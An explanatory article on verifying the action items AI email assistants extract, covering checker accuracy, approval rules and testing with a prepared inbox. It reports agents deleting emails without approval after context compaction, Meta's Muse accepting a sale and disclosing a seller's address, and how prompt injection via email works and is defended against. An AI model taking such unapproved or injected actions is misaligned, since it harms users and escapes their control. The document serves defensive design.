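The table runs three items from Helen's briefing through these tests.

| Test | Pay Northgate Print £240 by Friday 13 November | Send Tom Hale the signed VAT form by Friday 20 November | Tell Carla Benn whether 10:00 on Monday suits |
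|---|---|---|---|
| Source passage | "Your 200 leaflets are out for delivery." | "I file your VAT return on Friday 20 November." | "Does 10:00 on Monday still suit you?" |
| Passage in the email? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names, amounts, dates | £240 and 13 November are missing | All match | All match (her name is in the From line) |
| Checker | The email does not ask for payment | He files on the 20th but needs the form by the 17th | Supports every part |
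| Later messages | Not searched | None | None |
| Result | Withhold | Flag | Show |

If the model had invented a passage such as "Please pay £240 by Friday", the Northgate item would have failed at the exact match. The flagged version of the VAT item might look like this:

> Tom Hale needs a signed VAT form, but the date needs checking. He wrote: "I file your VAT return on Friday 20 November. Please send me the signed form by Tuesday 17 November."

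The software could instead let the model correct the date. The new version would have to go through every test again, since rewriting can introduce another error.

Searching for later messages would catch Helen's outdated dental item, because the surgery has already thanked her for confirming. The web host's discount and a fraudster's bill would still pass every test. Carla's request for a quote would remain missing, because the procedure can only test items the assistant has written.

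### Why a link to a real message proves little

The link beside each item in Google's AI Inbox helps a user who follows it, but it shows only that the linked message exists. Helen's false bill could link to a genuine email from Northgate Print with a plausible date. Retrieval makes this likely because it selects messages on the same subject as the item.

*ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI agents that write research reports, distinguishes invented sources from statements that misrepresent a real source. An exact match removes invented sources, but misrepresentations are harder to catch, and research on web citations suggests that they are common.

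*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write reports with links in answer to research questions drawn from a pool of 130. Software fetched each linked page and checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
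|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Support also fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's dropped from 78.6% when it was allowed two calls to its search tools to 16.7% when it was allowed 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources. If the same happens with mail, a briefing written from 200 messages at once will contain more mix-ups than one written from ten. A checker that reads one item and one email at a time avoids that problem.

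The support figures may be too low. The software attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so it may have tested sources against claims they weren't cited to support. The grader was a language model, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. Other tests have given quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another benchmark on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Developers therefore can't rely on published figures and have to measure their own products.

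You also can't judge a model's accuracy by how often it cites sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

An inbox assistant has an easier job than a research agent because it usually works from one short message, but models can add false claims even when summarising a text they have been given. Hobbs and Hinson quote an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often this happens. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them (5.6%), so waiting for a newer model is not a substitute for checking each item against the email.

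### How reliable the automatic checkers are

The usual test for such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

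Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for their program, which combines three models and is statistically tied with the best single model on the public leaderboard. They sell the program, but they finalized it before the test and published its answer to every claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for this purpose, so the best score has risen by only about two points since then. Results differ far more between datasets. The new program scored 90.6% on one and 60.0% on another, which was hard for every system.

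The average also combines two kinds of error, rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. The program accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% of supported claims but caught 66.6% of unsupported ones. The program did better on news summaries that were mostly right with one wrong detail. Of the 15 such claims that the program judged correctly and the single model got wrong, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. This supports checking each part of an action item separately.

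General-purpose models can do worse. Google's benchmark *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares candidate judge models with human ratings of 320 answers. The published percentages imply the following counts for the two judges Google chose.

| Judge | Bad answers caught (of 68) | Good answers wrongly rejected (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
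| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| One that approves everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Accuracy is misleading here because the useless judge in the last row scores highest. A single sentence about a single email should be easier to judge than the answers in this benchmark, which are long and draw on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

Checkers are especially likely to miss omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of reasoning and asked a model to find them. The model identified contradictions in every call and invented content in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. A missing condition leaves no wrong words to find, so a checker might pass "You have a settlement to claim" when the notice says only that Helen may be eligible. The separate question about omitted conditions is meant to reduce this risk.

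The central claim may be harder to check than the details. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,913 claims about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If this holds for email, a checker will be better at confirming that Northgate delivers leaflets than at deciding whether Helen owes money. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 checking models with 15 writing models, found that errors by stronger writing models were also harder to catch, partly because weaker ones tend to contradict themselves.

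### A checker that shares the writer's error

The simplest check is to send the item back to the model that wrote it, but this adds little evidence that the item is correct, because the second call has the same training and the same text. If the model mistook Tom Hale's filing day for the day he needs the form, it will probably misread his email the same way again.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) measured this effect in six small models that answered questions about medical images. When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers on average. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much, because 79% of the new answers repeated the error or agreed with it.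 The effect may be smaller in email, because a line of text is easier for a model to read than a scan.

Self-preference bias also appears in text, even when the right verdict is a matter of fact. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used instructions such as "no commas", which a program can verify. When an answer broke an instruction, some judges were up to about 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the writer's name reduced the bias by only about 8% in judges of medical answers.

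Checking with a different model helps. In *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, checks by a different model scored 0.821 and models' checks of themselves scored 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But models from different companies still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between chatbots and a newer kind of model that returns only probabilities.

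A developer should choose a checker from another company and still treat its agreement as only partial evidence that an item is correct. Exact matching and date comparison are crude, but they are also valuable because they don't depend on how a model reads a sentence.

### What deleting costs

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 candidate items, and 40 of them are not supported by the mail. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported items and wrongly rejects 5% of the 960 supported ones. It removes 36 unsupported items and 48 supported ones. Of the 916 items left, 4 are unsupported.

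The share of bad items drops from 4% to 0.4%, but most of the items the checker deletes are real tasks. If Helen gets five items a day, the 1,000 items cover 200 days, and the checker hides a real task from her about every four days.

Deletion is worthwhile if 36*C* is greater than 48*B*, where *C* is the harm of showing a bad item and *B* is the benefit of showing a good one. For that, the harm has to exceed the benefit by more than a third. With the illustrative values used earlier for an entry in a list (*B* = 10, *C* = 2), deletion avoids 72 points of harm but loses 480 points of benefit, so the checker would make the list much worse. For an interrupting alert (*B* = 10, *C* = 15), it avoids 540 and loses 480, which is a slight improvement.

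More generally, let *u* be the share of candidate items that are unsupported, *t* the share of those that the checker catches, and *w* the share of supported items that it wrongly rejects. Deleting pays if

*utC* > (1 − *u*)*wB*

With *B* equal to *C* and the rates above, *u* has to be more than about 5.3%. Deletion becomes harder to justify as the writing model improves, because there are fewer bad items to remove and the checker still rejects good ones.

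The rates assumed in the table are also optimistic. Hobbs and Hinson measured them on meeting summaries, which are probably closer to email than most of their datasets.

| Checker | Catches | Wrongly rejects | Bad items removed | Good items removed | Bad items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 90% | 5% | 36 | 48 | 4 |
| Their program, three models | 72.7% | 11.9% | 29 | 114 | 11 |
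| One of its models alone | 64.7% | 2.7% | 26 | 26 | 14 |

On these figures, the three-model program catches three more bad items than the single model but loses 88 more good ones. The single model has only slightly higher balanced accuracy (81.0% against 80.4%), so a developer who compared only those scores would choose it without seeing how different the two lists would be.

A second checker can reduce the four bad items remaining in the example. If its errors were independent of the first checker's, it would leave 0.4 bad items on average. If it missed 60% of the four because the two checkers tend to miss the same items, it would leave 2.4. In both cases it would also reject about 46 more good items, assuming that it, like the first checker, wrongly rejects 5% of the good items it checks.

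#### When to flag instead

Flagging keeps the 48 good items. Helen would see 84 flags in 200 days, or about one every two and a half days, and she could settle many of them by glancing at the sender's words. Flagging is better than deleting when losing a real task would do serious harm and the user can resolve the doubt quickly. For example, a possible tax deadline should stay in the briefing even if the checker flags the date as doubtful.

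Deleting an item is better when there is no evidence for it. If the cited email isn't in the mailbox or doesn't contain the passage, the assistant has nothing to quote to Helen, and "I may have invented this bill" would only worry her. It also makes sense to delete trivial items, and to drop an alert when the item can go in the list instead.

A flag has to state the problem. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments on claims about website data. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate when the software highlighted where a claim conflicted with its evidence than when it gave no explanation. The researchers are cautious about whether this leads to better decisions. Still, "£240 does not appear in this email" gives Helen something to look for, unlike "AI can make mistakes", which applies to every line.

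The three-model program in the table would flag 143 of the 1,000 items, and four out of five of those items would be correct. Hobbs and Hinson warn that such false alarms teach people to ignore a checker.

### What the user should open

Most people don't open the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using several chatbots. ChatGPT users checked references most often, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction still stayed high. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits, according to the passage quoted in TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*.

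Neither study covers email, and people may check a message about their own money more often than a fact about the world. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Those who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The link between checking and lower trust is a correlation, so doubt may have prompted the check instead of resulting from it.

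A developer shouldn't rely on users following links. The assistant can show the source passage directly under the item, with the email's sender and date, so that Helen can compare the two in a few seconds. She should look for an actual request, check that it is addressed to her, and see whether the amount and date in the item are also in the passage. This would expose the Northgate bill at once, but it might miss the VAT error if the assistant shows only the sentence about the filing day.

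Opening every email would defeat the purpose of the assistant. At 20 seconds per item, checking all 916 items in the example takes about five hours and finds at most four errors, or roughly 76 minutes per error. That much time is worth spending to prevent a missed flight, but not to correct a reminder about leaflets. An item is worth checking every time if an error would have serious consequences or be hard to undo.

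| Subject | What to read in the original |
|---|---|
| Money | Who is asking, the exact amount, the account, and whether a payment has already gone out |
| Law | The deadline, what to send and to whom, and any "if", "unless" or "may" |
| Health | The date and place, the name of the test or medicine, and instructions such as not eating beforehand |
| Travel | The date, the local time, the airport or station, and which leg of the journey they belong to |

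The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I don’t use AI to write my emails* follows a similar rule. She opens the original for exact quotes, firm deadlines and final decisions, and before she adds anything to her calendar. She has noticed that a summary can turn a disagreement between two people into a consensus. A single quoted sentence won't reveal that mistake, so for decisions reached in a long thread, the user has to read the last few messages as well as the one the assistant cites. For an unexpected bill, the user should also phone the supplier, because the original may itself be false.

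## Limiting what the assistant may do on the strength of an item

Some faulty items will get past every check, and the damage they do depends on what the user allows the assistant to do. If it can only write a briefing, Helen Marsh spends a few minutes searching because of the false bill from Northgate Print. If it can also pay bills, she could lose £240.

### From reading to paying

The table follows the false bill through six powers.

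| Power | What the assistant might do | Can Helen undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | List the bill in her briefing | She can ignore the line |
| Drafting | Write to Northgate to ask where to send the £240 | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Changing the calendar | Enter "Pay Northgate Print £240" on Friday | Yes, unless the entry also sent invitations |
| Sending | Send the email to Northgate | Only if her mail program delays sending for a few seconds |
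| Deleting | Delete Northgate's real delivery notice after "dealing with" the bill | Usually, until the bin empties |
| Paying | Pay £240 | Only with help from Northgate, the bank or the card company |

Deleting an email is often easier to undo than sending one, although it sounds worse, because most mail services keep deleted messages for some weeks. But Helen has to notice the deletion within that time. A sent email usually gets a reply, but nothing draws attention to a deleted one, and someone who has stopped reading her inbox may not look for it until it is permanently gone.

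A calendar entry is easy to remove, but it can make a false item look true. If the assistant enters the payment on Thursday and reads the calendar again on Friday, it finds what looks like a note from Helen, which then serves as a source for the fabricated item. The software should label every entry the assistant makes and never accept one as evidence for a new item.

Even reading has lasting effects. Disconnecting an app from Claude Duet stops it from reading anything new there, but Duet keeps what is already in its memory until the user resets it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* mentions security professionals who advise people to limit what they share with such agents.

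Users can often set these powers one by one. In the Claude apps, they can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action, so Claude might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026. It can now also draft, send and organise email, but only after a company's administrator has enabled the write tools, according to Anthropic's release notes. A read-only connection is a sensible way to start, since it is enough to produce every item in Helen's briefing.

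### Claude Duet's rules

Anthropic announced Duet in October 2026 with a promise, quoted by ETV Bharat, that the agent would ask before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything. Other rules appear in Anthropic's later account of Duet's security, summarised by Help Net Security, and in The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

| Rule | Actions |
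|---|---|
| Duet waits for approval | Sending messages, paying, signing, deleting |
| Duet needs new approval every time | Certain actions, including payments and creating accounts |
| Duet may not do it even with approval | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, entering someone else's account |
| An automatic classifier decides | Other actions |

At the launch, Anthropic promised that Duet would ask before sending any message, but Help Net Security writes that it asks before sending "potentially sensitive" ones. If a faulty item leads Duet to write a polite reminder to someone who has already replied, the reminder contains nothing sensitive, so under the narrower rule Duet might send it without Helen seeing it.

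The classifier checks whether an action matches what the user wants. It runs separately from the model that carries out the task, which is meant to protect it from instructions hidden in web pages. Another classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for private information. Duet also has instructions never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. It may share health and financial details with explicit consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent.

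A false item can lead the user to give that consent. Suppose Duet tells Helen that her insurer needs a medical certificate, although the insurer never asked for one. If she answers "send it", she has given an explicit instruction, so the privacy check may let the certificate through. Anthropic also acknowledges that, during the preview, the check may miss sensitive information or stop harmless messages.

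Anthropic warns that Duet can misjudge urgency. Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet, l'agente AI di Anthropic* points out that a user might therefore get no alert when it matters. Approval rules don't prevent this, because if Duet overlooks a deadline or misses a change between two checks, it proposes no action for Helen to refuse.

### The instruction that got lost

An approval rule is much weaker if it exists only in the conversation. When a long session nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out a condition the user set at the start.

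In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told the open-source assistant OpenClaw to confirm before acting and had then watched it delete her inbox. Her report prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*, with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

1. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to review the inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to".
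2. Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it.
3. A prepared message, such as "continue", told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletion.

The researchers combined 20 random starts with five versions of the last message, which made 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
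| After compaction, when the user's next message repeated the rule | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

In one session that the paper describes, the user had asked for suggestions, but compaction produced a summary that gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The summary had in effect created a distorted item, and the agent acted on it by deleting ten emails.

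The rates may not apply to Duet or dots, because the experiment used one model and one way of summarising. Sessions with the same random start probably resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent trials. But the agent obeyed the rule every time before compaction, which suggests it had understood the rule.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 user instructions in long conversations, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Stronger wording helped somewhat. With one summariser, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share from 24% to 38%. Summaries also tended to keep instructions more often when they came near the end of the conversation or when the user repeated them.

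The proposed remedy is to keep standing instructions out of the summary. A second, smaller model reads each of the user's messages and copies any standing instructions into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. In the three settings, the list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. The researchers also gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the instruction. The share of answers that followed it rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

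The smaller model reads only what the user writes, so the design also keeps a sentence in an email from becoming a standing instruction by this route. The researchers point out that the design can't guarantee obedience. In the inbox experiment, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions when the rule was repeated.

A check in ordinary code is safer. The program can block the deletion of an email unless it has a record that the user approved that particular deletion, and the check still works if a summary omits every mention of approval. According to Help Net Security, Duet's approval request also sits outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can supply the approval.

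### An offer accepted on Facebook Marketplace

An approval rule also has to cover the right actions. In September 2026, a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace reported that Meta's agent Muse had accepted an offer, given out his address and said he was there. If his account is accurate, he could still have cancelled the sale with an apology, but he could not take back the address, and a buyer might already have been on the way.

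Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). A chat with a buyer is neither an email nor a purchase, so a rule worded that way would not necessarily cover it. Duet's launch promise would cover it because the promise applies to any message. The narrower version might cover a message containing the address but not "Yes, that price is fine", which commits the seller without revealing anything private.

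Developers could avoid such gaps by basing the rules on what a message does rather than which app sends it. The assistant would need approval for any message that accepts an offer, makes a promise or reveals where the user is. It should also never state where the user is unless the user has just told it, because even a correct calendar entry shows only where the user planned to be.

### Why an email must not give orders

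Tom Hale's email to Helen includes the sentence "Please send me the signed form by Tuesday 17 November". The assistant should turn this into an action item. A sender's request can give Helen a reason to act, but the assistant should not send the form without her permission.

A language model doesn't reliably distinguish Helen's instructions from the contents of her mail. It receives both as text, and it has been trained to follow instructions in text. Labels such as "this part is an email" help, but the model may still follow an instruction inside the email as if Helen had written it. When somebody plants such an instruction on purpose, the attack is called prompt injection. The same mistake can happen without an attacker. For example, a client might forward Helen a note, written for the client's colleague, that ends "please delete the earlier version". An assistant that obeyed it would delete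 one of Helen's files.

Anthropic describes two layers of defence in Claude Code, its programming agent. A filter scans outside text before the model reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. A classifier then judges each action before it runs. Both can make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges in a post on containing agents that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

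*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting what an agent can do once it has read text from outside. Two of its designs suit email particularly well.

In the first approach, the model plans its steps before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the boss at a known address. Because the plan is already fixed, text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a third step, though it can still distort the content of the email.

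The second design divides the work between two models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the text of the mail. The other reads the mail but has no tools. Suppose Helen asks the assistant to put Tom's deadline in her calendar. The first model plans the steps, the second finds the date in Tom's email, and ordinary code creates the entry only if the second model's answer is a date.

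Neither design makes an item correct, since the code accepts any valid date, including the wrong one from Tom's email.

Both designs also start from a user's request, which a proactive assistant often doesn't have because it reads the mail to find out what needs doing. A developer can still apply the same principle by letting the part that reads mail produce only a list. When Helen chooses an item, her choice becomes the request that a new plan starts from. The assistant then can't finish such a task overnight, though that ability is much of what the vendors are selling.

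### What an approval does not correct

An approval step lets the user check an action, but when an item is faulty, the mistake is in the reason for the action. Duet's approval request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. For the Northgate bill, the request might read "Pay Northgate Print £240", which describes the payment accurately. Helen could check every detail on the screen and still not discover that Northgate never billed her.

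The automatic check may not help either, because paying a printer matches Helen's wishes if she has asked the assistant to pay her bills on time. According to Mynavi News, Duet can pay through Link, a digital wallet that uses a virtual card so that the seller never gets the real card number. This reduces the risk of card theft but doesn't stop the £240 from leaving her account.

Messages have the same weakness. In Livain's case, the agent treated the other side as having stopped replying, although the reply had already arrived. If it had drafted a reminder, he would have seen a polite, well-written email and would have had to open the thread to catch the error.

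In one of Anthropic's examples of a decision that needs approval, an agent that helps with expenses finds that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. The agent should get a person's approval before canceling any. A manager can easily decide whether to cancel a subscription nobody uses, but the approval request has to show how the agent determined whether anybody uses it.

Refusing an action doesn't correct the item either. Helen might decline the payment because she wants to pay next week, or because she owes nothing. If the software records both as "declined", it may prompt her again tomorrow. The request should therefore show the evidence for the item and let her reject the item as well as the action.

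| | Action only | Action and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pay Northgate Print £240? | Pay Northgate Print £240? |
| Reason | (none) | Northgate wrote on 11 November: "Your 200 leaflets are out for delivery." I found no bill. |
| Choices | Approve, Decline | Approve, Not now, I don't owe this |

The reason shown beside the request makes it clear that the request is wrong, and good software would not make it at all. If Helen presses "I don't owe this", the software should also remove everything it created from the item, such as the calendar entry, the draft to Northgate and any note in its memory. Otherwise it can recreate the false bill from one of them.

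### How carefully people approve

The best available measurement of how people treat approval requests comes from programming, not email. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, argues that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

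The 93% approval rate is not by itself proof of carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, and 40 of them rest on faulty items. A user who rejects all 40 and a user who rejects none of them could both approve 930 requests in total.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests approved | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
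| Good requests refused | 30 of 960 | 70 of 960 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

To tell them apart, a developer needs to know how many of the faulty requests people approve. Anthropic's observation about attention is more direct evidence of the problem, but it may not carry over fully to email. A programmer may see dozens of requests in an afternoon, many for changes that are easy to reverse, while somebody who gets one payment request a week may read it closely.

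To reduce the number of approval requests in programming, Anthropic uses auto mode, in which a classifier approves most actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can give more attention to the requests that remain, but a classifier that checks whether an action fits the user's wishes can approve an action based on a false item, just as a tired user can. Anthropic advises people to review the work closely or go back to approving actions themselves when money, important files or messages in their name are involved. In its account of Duet, it also calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" and says it plans to keep adjusting how often the agent requests approval.

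An inbox assistant can ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Suppose Helen's assistant proposes 30 actions a day, three of them hard to undo, and she is willing to spend one minute a day on approvals. If it asks about all 30, she has two seconds for each. If it asks only about the three, she has 20 seconds for each, about long enough to read the sender's words beside the request. The assistant can take the other 27 actions without asking and show them in a daily list of changes with an "undo" button beside each one. Some of them will rest on faulty items, so the list should include only changes that Helen can still reverse when she reads it.

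## Testing an assistant on a prepared inbox

Vendors' warnings don't include error rates, but a tester can estimate them with a prepared inbox, which is a set of messages written for the test and a list of the correct action items for each day. A developer can add the prepared inbox to the software's regular tests. Anyone else can send the messages to a spare email account and connect the assistant to it.

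### Building the inbox

The tester first invents the user, here Helen Marsh. Her profile has to record facts that her mail doesn't contain, such as whether she wants the web host's discount, what she has arranged by phone and which jobs belong to somebody else. The tester then writes the messages, including some that are easy to misjudge.

| What to include | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
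| Known tasks, some in awkward places | Helen promises a client a sketch in the last line of a long reply | Missed |
| Near-misses | A supplier who often bills her sends only a delivery notice | Fabricated |
| Cancelled requests | A client asks for a quote and withdraws the request two days later in a new thread | Outdated |
| Promotional deadlines | A paint shop sends a "final notice" about a discount | Irrelevant |
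| Long threads | A client changes the size of a sign in message 19 of 20 | Distorted |
| Days with nothing to do | Newsletters, receipts and a thank-you note arrive | Any faulty item |

Writing some days of the test inbox in two versions that differ by one message helps catch assistants that would otherwise pass by luck. For example, a client might withdraw a request for a quote in one version but not in the other. An assistant that lists the quote both times has missed the withdrawal, and one that omits it both times may have missed the request.

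The tester should write the answer key before running the assistant, because a fluent item can persuade a reader that it is correct. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots address needs that users only imply, sets its scoring rules before the chatbot answers and hides them from the chatbot. The key must also rely only on what the assistant could have known at the time. If the client withdraws his request at noon, a briefing from seven that morning that lists the quote is still correct. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) sets the same condition for tests of programming agents and recommends that developers report how often the agent stayed silent.

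### Running the test

A reasonable first test has 30 different days, 20 with tasks and 10 without, and runs each day five times. That makes 150 briefings, and about 300 items if the assistant shows three on each day with tasks and none on the others.

Repeated runs are useful only if each starts from the same point. A note that the assistant saved in the first run could affect the second, so the tester has to clear its memory, drafts and calendar entries between runs. The software's clock must also match the date in the test scenario, or "tomorrow" will mean the wrong day. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents on copies of four office programs and gave every run a fresh copy with identical contents. Someone testing a finished product can't set its clock, and may have to send the messages over a real week and open a new account for each run.

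In a separate set of runs, the tester breaks the connector on purpose. The sign-in expires, the search returns only its first page, a thread arrives without its latest messages, or an attachment won't open. These runs have a different answer key. When the sign-in has expired, for example, the only correct briefing is one that reports the failure. If the assistant lists a bill anyway, it either took the bill from its memory or made it up.

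Two people then label every item independently as correct, fabricated, distorted, outdated or irrelevant. They shouldn't know which version of the software produced it. Raw agreement between them can mislead when most items are good. If each person called nine items in ten correct at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A measure called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

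If the two labelers agree on 85% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They probably need clearer instructions before anyone can trust their labels.

Yes-or-no questions about facts make labelling easier. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office and personal tasks and wrote 5 to 15 such questions for each task. Even so, a person and the model that graded the runs sometimes disagreed. In one run, the agent extracted the wrong data but put it into the right structure, and the person and the model disagreed on whether the structure should count as correct. Similarly, a tester of action items has to decide in advance whether a real task with the wrong deadline counts as found.

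The same evaluation had a third answer, "not applicable", for a risk that the agent never encountered. One agent read only the titles of some reports, but the sensitive data was in their text. The grading model marked the agent as having protected the data, but the person argued that its ability to remove the data had not been tested. Likewise, an assistant that never fetched the paint shop's "final notice" has not shown that it can recognise a promotion. The tester needs the software's log to know whether the assistant fetched that email.

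### Six measures

A tester needs four measures besides precision and recall.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Fabricated items per 100 shown | 100 × fabricated items ÷ all items shown |
| Date accuracy | Reported tasks with the right date ÷ reported tasks that have a date in the answer key |
| Correct abstention | Empty-day briefings with no items ÷ all empty-day briefings |
| Consistency | Items in both of two runs ÷ items in either run, averaged over all pairs of runs |

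Suppose an assistant is run three times on the same day. The first run lists the VAT form and the quote, the second lists both plus a false bill, and the third lists only the VAT form. The three pairs of runs share 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 of their items, so consistency, the average of these, is 0.5. An assistant that lists only the same false bill in every run would score 1, so high consistency does not show that an assistant is accurate.

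A report of the number of fabricated items per 100 should also give the length of the list. At two per 100, an assistant that shows five items a day produces a false one about every ten days, and one that shows 50 produces one every day. For alerts, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes counting false interventions per hour of observation, which is closer to what an interrupted user notices. It also warns that when needs are rare, a system can reach high accuracy by always staying silent. In the earlier example of 120 messages with five tasks, silence is the right response to 96% of the messages.

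Two very different assistants can have the same F1 score. F1 is twice the number of correct items, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number of faulty items and the number of missed tasks. Both assistants in this example have 100 real tasks to find, and all their faulty items are fabricated.

| | Cautious assistant | Eager assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks found | 75 | 99 |
| Tasks missed | 25 | 1 |
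| Fabricated items | 0 | 32 |
| Precision | 100% | 76% |
| Recall | 75% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first assistant misses a quarter of what Helen has to do, and the second invents 24 of every 100 items it shows her. A published F1 score can hide this difference. *HALO* (2026), a newer test of proactive agents, cites a 2024 system by Lu and colleagues that had an F1 of 66.47% for proposing tasks from a user's activity. A system could get that score if half its suggestions were wrong but it missed almost nothing, or if almost all its suggestions were right but it missed half the user's needs.

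### How many items are enough

A clean result on a small test proves less than it seems to. Suppose none of the 300 items is fabricated. If the true rate were 1%, a test of this size would still come out clean about once in 20 times (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The highest rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

where *n* is the number of items. For 300 items, *p* is 0.99%, and a quick approximation is 3/*n*. At ten items a day, a user sees 3,650 a year, so the clean test is compatible with about 36 fabricated items a year. Finding even a few raises the limit.

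| Fabricated items among 300 | Rate in the test | Highest compatible rate | Per year at ten items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 36 |
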